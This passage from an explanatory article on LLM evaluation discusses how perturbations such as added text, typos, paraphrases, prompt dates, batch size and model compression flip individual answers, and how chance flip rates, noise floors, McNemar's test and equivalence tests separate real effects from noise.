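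All of them caused instability. The earlier questions and answers caused the most on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, perhaps because they look most like the task. This matters in practice because a long conversation with a chatbot has the same form. But these texts may contain something relevant by chance, so their effects are harder to interpret than those of pseudo-words.

No kind of text was the most harmful on every benchmark. Pseudo-words caused the largest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro and the smallest on SimpleQA. Different kinds of text affected partly overlapping sets of questions, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

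Just ten tokens of pseudo-words (a few made-up words) caused noticeable instability. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text lengthened from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100.

Longer text also changed which questions were affected. The correlation between the changes from 10 tokens and those from 100 tokens was 0.59 for GPT-5.4 and 0.54 for GPT-5.5. Between 10 and 10,000 tokens, the correlation fell to 0.08 and 0.24, respectively. A developer who tests a system with short prompts will probably miss the questions that fail in long ones.

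A model can become more accurate but less stable. Zhang and colleagues compared two open models with versions further trained to follow instructions. This time they used 1,000-token contexts and read the probability of the right option directly, so they had no sampling noise to correct. For Gemma 4 12B, the extra training raised accuracy on MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

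A model with more right answers has more that can become wrong, which could explain part of the increase in instability. It can't explain much of the increase for Qwen3.5-9B, whose accuracy rose by only 1.3 points while its instability rose from 3.7 to 6.3.

### Typos, confused words and paraphrases

Small edits to the question itself also flip answers in both directions. In Tran's test of easily confused words, about 50 answers (4.3%) changed on each model, while accuracy fell by 0.85 points on average, a net loss of about ten answers. If all 50 changes were between right and wrong, roughly 30 right answers became wrong and 20 wrong answers became right.

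Tran offers these numbers as a preview of a larger study and doesn't name the models. For three other edits, the paper gives only the average fall in accuracy, which was 2.30 points for realistic typos, 1.88 for stretched letters and 0.34 for doubled spaces. The individual flips it lists for these edits all go from right to wrong, so we can't tell how many answers changed in total. The 0.34-point fall for doubled spaces, for example, shows only that at least four answers went from right to wrong on an average model.

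The much higher rates that Han and colleagues found on arithmetic problems aren't comparable with Tran's 4.3%, because they count only right-to-wrong cases.

The data on paraphrases are better. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword the questions from six benchmarks and used other models to discard rewordings that changed the meaning. Human annotators agreed with those checks about 97% of the time. Most questions had about seven to ten wordings, and between 18 and 21 models answered every version with greedy decoding.

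On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the median model answered 55% of questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The share was 37% on MMLU and between 20% and 24% on two mathematics benchmarks and a test of tool use. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, because most models got most of those questions wrong in every wording.

These shares are much larger than Tran's 4.3%, but they include every question for which any one wording gives a different result. If nine rewordings each flipped a different 4% of the questions, 36% would count, although a user who tried one rewording would see only 4% flip. In a smaller test with four models, Faghih and colleagues used a measure closer to an ordinary flip rate. They compared wordings two at a time and found that up to 16.4% of the pairs differed in correctness.

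Neither the shares of mixed questions nor the pairwise figure shows whether rewording broke more answers than it corrected.

The original wording can also be unrepresentative. The median model got the benchmark's own wording right and most other wordings wrong, or the reverse, on 11.3% of MMLU questions and 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions. Anyone who studies such a question as an example of what the model can or can't do will draw the wrong conclusion.

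This spread affects which model looks better. On the tool-use test, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly the same average accuracy across wordings. Qwen3 1.7B was 6.8 points better when only one of five differently worded attempts had to succeed, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points better when all five had to. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the ranking reversed between these two criteria in about half.

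### When the average moves too

Gains and losses don't always cancel. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace words in benchmark questions with synonyms and, separately, to rearrange sentences without changing the words. Across 23 models, synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and rearranging by 1.6. A fall of 7.7 points means at least 7.7% of answers went from right to wrong.

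But some of these edits weren't harmless, because the synonyms also replaced words in the answer options. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs", which is the name of his theory, became "Ladder of necessities". A person who knew the theory well might hesitate over the new version.

On SQuAD, where a model has to find an answer in a passage, Kostić and colleagues did not change the answer text. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the share of exact matches by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the smaller drop is consistent with the idea that reworded options caused part of the loss on MMLU.

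Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tried a wider range of edits, which they sorted into four groups: changes to words, such as typos and missing spaces; padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt; added framing, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrases. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the worst edit in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

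| Model | Words | Padding | Framing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and similar edits lowered the scores of all models, including the commercial ones, by several points. Damaged words carry less information, so losses should outnumber gains. The drop from padding is harder to justify, because putting quotation marks around a prompt removes no information. Yet padding lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 20 percentage points.

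Each number in the table is the worst result in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit. Combining edits does more harm. With certain pairs of edits, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by up to about 45%.

The edits lower some models' scores more than others', so they also change which model ranks first. A single edit altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines changed the order most, while putting spaces around punctuation or splitting words changed it much less. One swap between two nearly tied models counts as a changed ranking, and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so the 63% figure is less dramatic than it sounds.

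They don't express their main result as a flip rate, but we can convert it into an approximate one. They split the variance in a model's results into a part that comes from some items being harder than others and a part that comes from the same item having different results in different versions. If a model gets an item right in a share p of its versions, the variance within that item is p(1 − p). Two versions drawn at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). So:

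flip rate between two random versions ≈ 2 × average within-item variance

Romanou and colleagues found that about half of the total variance was within items for most open models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model with accuracy a has a total variance of a(1 − a), which is 0.16 at 80% accuracy. At that accuracy, a within-item share of a half corresponds to a flip rate of about 16%, and a quarter to about 8%. Some of these flips are due to chance rather than the edits, and a single run per version isn't enough to separate the two.

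### Code and medicine

Wang and colleagues counted flips in both directions for code using CodeGen, a 2022 model that solved fewer than a third of the problems at baseline. A current model that solves nearly all of them would have few wrong answers to correct, so its flips would be mostly negative.

Tool use is the closest thing to programming in the newer data, because a model has to produce a correctly structured call to a piece of software. Faghih and colleagues found that between a fifth and a quarter of these requests succeeded with some wordings and failed with others.

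In medicine, Kostić and colleagues used AMEGA, which checks free-form answers about clinical cases against 1,337 criteria drawn from treatment guidelines. Synonyms lowered every model's score, but by no more than 4.0 points out of 50, and the change was statistically significant for only nine of the 23 models. A steady total may again hide changes in both directions. For example, if a model responds to a reworded case by adding a necessary test it had left out and omitting a drug warning it had included, its score may not change. Counting flips in this kind of task would require comparing results on individual criteria.

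### Very easy questions

Flips might matter less if they occurred only on hard questions, where models are unsure anyway. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related ones.

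The best five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they were right at least once in every family of related questions. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated tries and the questions in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model reached 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between being right at least once and being right every time.

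The fall from about 97% to 86% is close to what one would expect if the leading models made rare, scattered mistakes. If four independent tries each succeed 97% of the time, all four will succeed only 88.5% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that these models are especially sensitive to wording.

The score isn't a flip rate either, because the questions in a family are closely related tasks, not just rewordings of one question, and the score doesn't record whether a change went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed in testing, so the benchmark would produce more failures than a random set of easy questions.

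Even so, a model that answers an easy question correctly may get the next similar one wrong. Of the remaining mistakes, 73% involved looking at pictures.

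## How many flips would happen without the perturbation?

Some answers flip even when the prompt stays the same, so the flip count after a perturbation can include flips that the perturbation didn't cause. The chance flip rate is the flip rate between two runs of the original prompts. It is close to zero on some tasks, but on others it is large enough to account for most of a perturbation's apparent effect.

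### The chance of a flip between identical runs

Let p be an item's correctness probability, and suppose the model answers the same prompt twice, independently. It is right and then wrong with probability p(1 − p), and wrong and then right with probability (1 − p)p. So:

chance of a flip = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that an item flips between two independent runs of the same prompt is zero if the model always or never gets it right. It is 18% if the model gets the item right 90% of the time, and it peaks at 50% if the model gets it right half the time. Flips in either direction are equally likely, so chance alone produces nearly equal numbers of gains and losses.

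Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 items right, gets 200 right half the time, and always gets 100 wrong. Its average accuracy is 80%. Between two runs with the same prompts and settings, about 100 of the 200 uncertain items flip, about 50 in each direction.

The earlier 1,000-item example also started from 80% accuracy, and the perturbation produced 110 flips, 60 negative and 50 positive. If the model had the mix of items described here, that result would be no evidence that the perturbation had any effect, because two runs with the same prompts would produce 100 flips, give or take about 7, and their scores would typically differ by up to 10 items.

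You can't work out the number of chance flips from accuracy alone. A model that always gets the same 800 items right and the other 200 wrong also scores 80%, but it has no chance flips, so the perturbation would have caused all 110. If the model instead had a 0.8 probability of getting each item right, you would expect 320 chance flips. Measuring the actual number requires running the baseline more than once.

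### Regression to the mean

Of the 800 items that the model gets right on the first run in the mix above, it always gets 700 right and got the other 100 right by luck. On a second identical run, it gets about 50 of those 100 wrong, so 6.3% of the right answers seem to break. Similarly, 50 of the 200 wrong answers, or 25%, seem to improve. These figures are almost the same as the 7.5% and 25% in the earlier example.

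If we pick items because a model got them right once, some of those answers were right by luck, and the model will do worse on the group next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A study that starts from the items a model got right and counts how many a perturbation breaks will therefore find some damage even if the perturbation is harmless. The matching gains are among the items the study left out. Right-to-wrong counts like those of Han and colleagues include any such chance losses.

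Stricter selection reduces the number of flips that happen without the perturbation. If we keep only items that the model got right on two baseline runs, 750 remain and about 25 of them (3.3%) fail on the next run. If we require correct answers on five baseline runs, about 706 remain and about 3 fail.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how strongly the baseline score can predict the direction of change, though it compares successive versions of a model rather than different prompts. Each version answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, and Cacioli called a change reliable if it was larger than variation between runs would usually produce. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B. Of 454 questions with a baseline accuracy of 20% or less, 163 reliably improved and none reliably got worse. Of 187 questions with a baseline accuracy of 80% or more, 105 reliably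 got worse and none reliably improved.

Luck can't explain all of this, because ten runs measure accuracy on a question fairly well. It is partly because a question near 0% accuracy has almost no room to fall and one near 100% has almost no room to rise. Cacioli also left out questions that both versions always got wrong or always got right. A question that the old version never got right therefore stayed in the analysis only if the new version got it right at least once. This rule accounts for some of the improvement on the questions with the lowest initial accuracy and, in the same way, some of the decline on those with the highest.

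Cacioli argues that the models also really changed, since the newer Llama got worse at physics and the newer Qwen got worse at law, while regression to the mean should affect all subjects alike. That seems right, but in a test that uses only items with high baseline scores, even a perturbation that moves scores up and down at random will look harmful, because those scores can hardly go up.

### Variation under greedy decoding

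In practice, greedy decoding makes chance flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes after that may be different.

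Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a tie of this kind. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of processors. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across setups. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation with BF16 was about 1 point. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs from the same model, prompt and hardware just by switching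 between two 16-bit formats.

Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured how often answers flip between right and wrong when the prompts stay the same. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 3,380 questions from five benchmarks with greedy decoding. Restarting the software and sending the same requests again changed 24.6% of the texts but flipped only 1.38% of the results. Sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.72%. Rane then switched to routines that add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. This made every text identical from run to run but slowed the model by about 4%.

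Long answers flip more often, because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. When Rane reordered the requests, about 6% of results flipped on a mathematics benchmark with long solutions, compared with less than half a percent on MMLU. Short, structured outputs can be very stable. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) sent each of 150 tool-use requests ten times to each of three models at temperature 0. Only one request changed between right and wrong for the first model, three for the second and four for the third.

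Tasks with many steps are at the other end. In *AutoOnboarder*, Arora and Liu (2026) built software agents that read patient records and fill in insurance forms, taking up to 55 steps per case. They ran two of these agents three times each on the same 180 cases. The standard deviation of the overall score stayed below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 19 cases changed between success and failure for one agent and 24 for the other. On average, about 7% of cases flipped between two runs for the first agent and about 9% for the second.

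A language model used as the grader can add flips of its own. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), four models judged the same responses ten times at temperature 0. The share of items whose verdict changed ranged from 0.13% for one judge to between 5% and 10% for another. A chance flip rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to another study with a different task, server or grader.

### The date in the system prompt

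The software that prepares a request for a chat model often adds today's date to the system prompt, the text that the model reads before the user's message. A test repeated a day later may therefore use slightly different prompts, even if the questions and settings are the same.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured this effect in six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: exam questions from MMLU, arithmetic problems, instructions with checkable constraints, and programming tasks. None of the right answers depends on the date. Each model answered 96 items per benchmark with greedy decoding under a baseline date and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, with everything else fixed. When they reran the baseline date, every output was identical, character for character, so the date alone accounts for any difference between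 dates.

The study compared all 36 pairs of dates for each combination of model and benchmark. In the median combination, 6.6% of items flipped between two dates, while accuracy changed by 2.3 points. In the most unstable combination, 23.7% of items flipped. On programming tasks, SmolLM3 flipped on 20.5% of items, but its score changed by only 3.5 points.

Some of these flips come from reasoning errors. One question was to find the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. With the date February 10, 2025, Llama 3.2 3B computed 1² + 1 = 2, didn't reduce it to 0, and concluded that there were no zeros. With February 12, it reduced the sum to 0 and answered correctly.

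Zahran and colleagues also made two smaller changes. Moving the date forward by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of items. Processing 8 requests at a time instead of 32, with the date unchanged, flipped 4.2%. The table shows the average percentage of items that flipped for each model.

| Model | Two random dates | Consecutive days | Batch size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
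| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.6 |

For the last four models, the number of flips is about the same whether the date moves by a day, moves by a year or more, or stays fixed while only the batch size changes. The simplest explanation is that these models have a number of nearly tied items, and almost any disturbance will flip some of them. For the two Llama models, however, random dates flip about twice as many items as consecutive days do. The date itself therefore has some effect on these two models, and their outputs depend mostly on the month.

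SmolLM3's high flip rate may be due partly to changes in whether it finished its answers. A response with no final answer counts as wrong, and at baseline SmolLM3 failed to finish 28 of its 96 programming answers within the length limit.

A change to the date in the prompt can easily distort a test of something else. If a researcher runs the baseline on Monday and a version with typos on Tuesday, the results will include flips caused by the new date, and the researcher will wrongly attribute them to the typos. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none fixes the date by default, so researchers should set it themselves and report it.

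### Measuring the chance flip rate

With greedy decoding, a fixed date and routines that don't depend on the batch, reruns can be identical. Any flip then comes from the perturbation. But people who use a commercial model through the internet usually can't control the batch, and many applications use sampling anyway. They need repeated runs:

1. Run the unperturbed prompts at least three times. Rane restarted the same setup three times, and the number of flips between two restarts ranged from 25 to 62. When the quietest pair served as the standard, an unchanged setup failed the test for excess flips.
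2. Alternate baseline runs with perturbed runs. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.37% of results changed between two identical runs. Two runs can't show whether the service was simply working badly during one of them.
3. Calculate the chance flip rate. If the model got an item right in k of n runs, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is 2k(n − k) ÷ n(n − 1). For an item that was right in 7 of 10 runs, this is 42 ÷ 90, or 47%. The average over all items is the chance flip rate.
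4. Do the same for the perturbed prompts, and compare both rates with the flip rate between baseline runs and perturbed runs.

The perturbed prompts need repeated runs too, because a perturbation can make correctness on an item more predictable. Suppose it raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.5 to 1. A baseline run and a perturbed run then differ in correctness half the time, but so do two baseline runs. Subtracting only the baseline's chance flip rate therefore gives zero, even though the perturbation had a large effect.

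Subtracting the average of the two chance flip rates solves this. If an item's correctness probability is p at baseline and q under the perturbation, a baseline run and a perturbed run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The result is zero if the perturbation has no effect and positive otherwise. For the item that rose from 0.5 to 1, it is 0.25. Averaged over all items, it is the mean squared change in correctness probability.

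### The bootstrap noise floor

Zhang and colleagues, who put meaningless text in front of questions, needed a different correction because their instability measure uses absolute changes. Chance inflates absolute changes even with many runs. If a model has a 0.5 probability of answering an item correctly in both conditions and answers it 20 times in each, the two measured accuracies will differ by about 13 percentage points on average.

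To estimate this inflation, they used a bootstrap, which creates artificial experiments by drawing repeatedly from real results. For each question, they drew at random from the 20 runs without added text to form an artificial baseline and ten artificial contexts. All the draws came from runs of the same prompt, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. They calculated instability and worst-tail degradation for the whole artificial experiment, repeated this 1,000 times, and called the average of each measure its noise floor. They then subtracted each noise floor from the observed value of that measure.

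The corrections are large relative to the observed instability for stable models. GPT-5.5's observed instability on MMLU-Pro was 4.6 points and its noise floor was 2.2, so chance accounted for almost half of it. For Mistral-Large-3 the figures were 10.2 and 1.8, so chance accounted for less than a fifth.

### Selecting with one set of runs and measuring with another

Worst-tail degradation is especially prone to regression to the mean, since some questions are in the worst-hit tenth only because the model happened to do well on them without the added text or badly with it. Using the same runs to select the questions and measure the loss therefore overstates the harm caused by the added text.

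Zhang and colleagues therefore also split the runs for each question into two halves. They used one half to find the worst tenth of questions and the other to measure how much those questions lost. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so it no longer inflates the loss. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits. The table shows worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

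| Model | Observed | Noise floor | After subtraction | Split runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.9 | 14.0 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.8 | 8.2 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

Both methods remove much of the apparent loss, but subtraction removes more because the noise floor assumes that luck alone decides which questions are in the worst tenth. When the added text really harms some questions, they displace some of the unlucky ones, so there is less luck to remove. The split gives an unbiased figure for the questions it selects, but it can miss some of the questions that the text harms most, so the true worst tenth is probably a little worse than the last column shows.

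The same method works for single flips. In the mix of 1,000 items, two identical runs produce about 50 negative flips. If we ran those 50 items again, the model would get about 25 right with either prompt, and the apparent drop in accuracy on them would disappear.

### What subtracting a noise floor does not fix

Subtracting the expected number of chance flips corrects the total, but it doesn't show which flips were due to chance. If a test produces 110 flips and the chance flip rate predicts 100, there is no way to tell which ten the perturbation caused.

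Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, show that individual flips are unreliable. They compared three versions of GPT, again with fixed prompts, and ran 900 questions 50 times on each version. They called a change reliable if it was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points. Then they picked one run per question and version at random, to mimic an ordinary test that runs each question once. Across three pairs of versions, this gave 175 negative flips. Only 87 of them were on questions that had reliably got worse, and 8 were on questions that had reliably improved. The rest were on questions with little change or an unclear result. Of the 202 reliable declines, 105 produced no flip.

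Cacioli found similar results with greedy decoding. A quarter of the 329 flips between single greedy runs were on questions with no reliable change, and 42% of the reliable changes produced no flip.

Subtracting a noise floor can also remove too much. If an item's probability of being answered correctly falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the measured fall will vary by chance between tests, but it will still average 60 points, so there is no inflation to remove. Subtracting a noise floor estimated as if nothing had changed therefore understates the fall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected figures are not unbiased estimates of the effect.

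Instability slightly above the noise floor may not be an effect of the perturbation. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the observed instability was 6.6 points and the noise floor was 5.3. The 95% confidence interval for the observed value, 5.2 to 8.2, includes the noise floor, so the 1.3-point difference could easily be chance.

The noise floor includes only the kinds of variation that occurred in the repeated runs. The bootstrap resamples only baseline runs, so it can't account for changes between the baseline and perturbed runs, such as a different date or a busier server. It also gives a floor of zero for a question the model answered correctly in all 20 runs, even though the model might get it wrong one time in fifty.

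Even a flip that isn't due to chance may have little to do with the content of the perturbation. In the date study, identical reruns never differed, so the chance flip rate was zero and subtracting it would remove no flips. Yet for most of the models, changing the batch size flipped just as many items as changing the date. To show that typos do harm because they are typos, a researcher would also have to test another trivial change, such as a different date, and find that it flips fewer answers.

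## How many prompts are needed to draw a conclusion from flips?

The number of prompts a study needs depends mainly on how often answers flip and how small a change in accuracy would matter. A thousand prompts are often too few. In the earlier 1,000-item example, one perturbation broke 60 answers and corrected 50, and another broke 10 and corrected none. Both lowered accuracy by one point, but only the second result is good evidence of harm.

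### McNemar's test

In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two percentages that come from the same people or items. When applied to prompts, the test uses only the items that flipped, because an item with the same result both times doesn't affect the net change. If a perturbation has no effect on overall accuracy, a flip is equally likely to be positive or negative, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the flips did. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

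With b flips in the more common direction and c in the other:

p = 2 × (probability of at least b heads in b + c fair tosses)

The factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the opposite direction. In 110 tosses, 60 or more heads come up about 20% of the time, so p for the 60/50 perturbation is about 0.39. The probability of ten heads in ten tosses is 1 in 1,024, so p for the 10/0 perturbation is about 0.002. With five flips or fewer, no split is uneven enough to be significant.

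In Tran's test of confusable words, a typical model lost roughly 30 correct answers and gained 20. That gives a p-value of about 0.20, so one such model's result is weak evidence of harm.

Chance flips are equally likely in both directions, so they don't bias the test, but they make a real effect harder to detect. The test needs every item, including those the model got wrong at baseline, because the chance gains that offset chance losses come from those items.

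The test detects only a net change, so a perturbation can flip a large share of answers without producing a significant result. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, had four models classify breast X-rays and then replaced specialist terms in the questions with neutral ones, such as "image" for "mammogram". When InternVL3 judged breast density, the rewording made 675 correct answers wrong and corrected 731 others. About a third of the answers flipped, but the two counts were too close for the difference to be significant.

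When Qwen2-VL assigned BI-RADS categories, which summarize a radiologist's findings, the rewording made 60 right answers wrong and corrected one wrong answer. The difference was statistically significant, although fewer than 2% of answers flipped. Qwen2-VL had been right only 3.0% of the time before the rewording, so it lost about half of its right answers.

### Testing only for harm

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided version of the test, which tests only for harm. This halves the p-value when losses outnumber gains, so the p-value would be about 0.20 for the 60/50 perturbation and about 0.001 for the 10/0 perturbation. Kübler and colleagues changed the model or the system running it, not the prompt. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks.

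| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Different hardware | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit version of the model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored context (KV-FP8) | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | Below 0.00001 |

FP8 and KV-FP8 flipped almost the same number of answers, but only KV-FP8 lowered accuracy significantly, by 0.8 points. The test also flagged a fall of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model (p = 0.025). That is much weaker evidence, because 13 compressed models were tested and one or more could reach that p-value by chance.

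Kübler and colleagues argue that there is no principled baseline for flips and conclude that researchers should judge compression by its effect on accuracy, not by its flip rate. They are right that a high flip rate doesn't establish a loss of accuracy, but repeated runs do provide a baseline. Rerunning the model or changing its software or hardware flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of results, and FP8 flipped many more. In a prompt study, that difference would be evidence of instability even though McNemar's test showed no harm.

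Their analysis also gives the number of items needed to detect a fall in accuracy. For the ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real fall:

n ≈ 7.85 × flip rate ÷ (net change)²

Detecting a one-point fall in accuracy takes about 8,600 items if the flip rate is 11%, but about 790 if it is 1%. More flips make the same fall harder to detect, because the gains and losses that cancel still add noise.

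Questions that never flip take compute to run without helping the test. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on MMLU-Pro with sampling and found that the result never changed on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another. But accuracy on the remaining questions alone is not the model's ordinary accuracy, so a researcher who wants to measure both flips and accuracy needs the full set.

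### Showing that a change is small

The 60/50 perturbation could still be harmful despite its p-value of 0.39, because the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a fall of about three points to a rise of about one. A smaller study would have a wider interval and be less likely to find harm, so treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety would reward researchers for testing too few items.

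To show that an effect is small, researchers can use an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists who make the same mistake. They first declare a margin, the smallest change in accuracy that would matter to them. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall as large as the margin and one to rule out a rise as large. Both must be significant at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the margin:

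90% interval = net change ± 1.645 × √((flip rate − net change²) ÷ n)

An equivalence test and McNemar's test can give four combinations of results. The table shows an example of each on 1,000 items with a margin of 2 points.

| Broken / corrected | 90% interval (points) | Significant change? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 10 | −1.0 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
| 10 / 0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Yes |
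| 60 / 20 | −5.5 to −2.5 | Yes | No |
| 60 / 50 | −2.7 to +0.7 | No | No |

The 10/0 perturbation does real harm, but less than the amount the researchers said would matter. The 60/50 result is inconclusive, and resolving it requires more data.

Researchers need to declare the margin before they see the results, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. For example, the 60/50 perturbation would pass with a margin of 3 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin that each result would pass, and treats these figures as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. This is a sensible approach for a study that had no margin.

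Passing an equivalence test also doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same. On a large enough test set, a perturbation could flip a third of all items and still have a net effect within the margin.

### How many items an equivalence test needs

If the perturbation really has no net effect, the number of items needed is:

n = (z_α + z_β/2)² × flip rate ÷ margin²

Here α is the significance level, β is the accepted chance of failing to show equivalence, and each z is the point on a standard bell curve that leaves that share in the upper tail. For a 5% level and an 80% chance of showing equivalence, the first factor is (1.645 + 1.282)², or about 8.56. With an 11% flip rate and a 2-point margin, the test requires about 2,360 items. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples this to about 9,400.

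Some published tables use 0.842 in place of 1.282, which gives about 1,700 items. That is too few, because chance can push the result past the margin in either direction, so the test would succeed only about 60% of the time. Lakens and Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, both split β between the two directions when the true difference is zero.

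If the perturbation really lowers accuracy by one point, the true drop is only one point short of the margin, and the number of items needed rises to about 6,800. A study with 190 items, the number Zhang and colleagues took from GPQA-Diamond, could support a margin of only about 7 points at an 11% flip rate.

Running each prompt several times can reduce the number of items needed if many flips are due to chance. With k runs of each version, researchers compare average scores for each item, and the flip rate in the formula becomes:

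(flip rate − chance flip rate) + chance flip rate ÷ k

The chance flip rate here is the average for the two versions. If it is 10% and the flip rate is 11%, ten runs per version reduce the 11% figure to 2% and the requirement to about 430 items. The total is then 8,600 model runs instead of 4,700, so repeating runs makes sense mainly when good questions are scarcer than computing time.

### An audit of compressed models

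*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides the largest record of gains and losses canceling out. There, too, the model changed and the prompt stayed the same. Singh collected published item-by-item results for compressed models and their originals, which gave 1,707 comparisons on individual tasks. The median flip rate was 12.0%, but the median net change was 2.2 points.

In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had the same score as the original, but some answers had flipped in 128 of them. The most extreme case was a test of 198 geography questions, on which 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.0 for that result, although a third of the answers had flipped.

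The collection consists of 1,398 comparisons from compressed versions of 2023 models, mostly by volunteers, and 309 from one company's newer versions of Llama 3.1. The newer models had a lower median flip rate (4.8%, compared with 13.7%), but their net changes were smaller by almost the same factor. About 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones were undetermined at a margin of 2 points.

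The five-to-one ratio partly reflects the size of the tests. Most of the comparisons use a single MMLU subject, which has few questions. On a 198-question test with a 12% flip rate, flips that went each way at random would leave an average net change of about 2 points. On a larger test, more of the gains and losses would cancel, and the ratio would be higher. The flip rates also include any flips that rerunning the same prompt would have produced.

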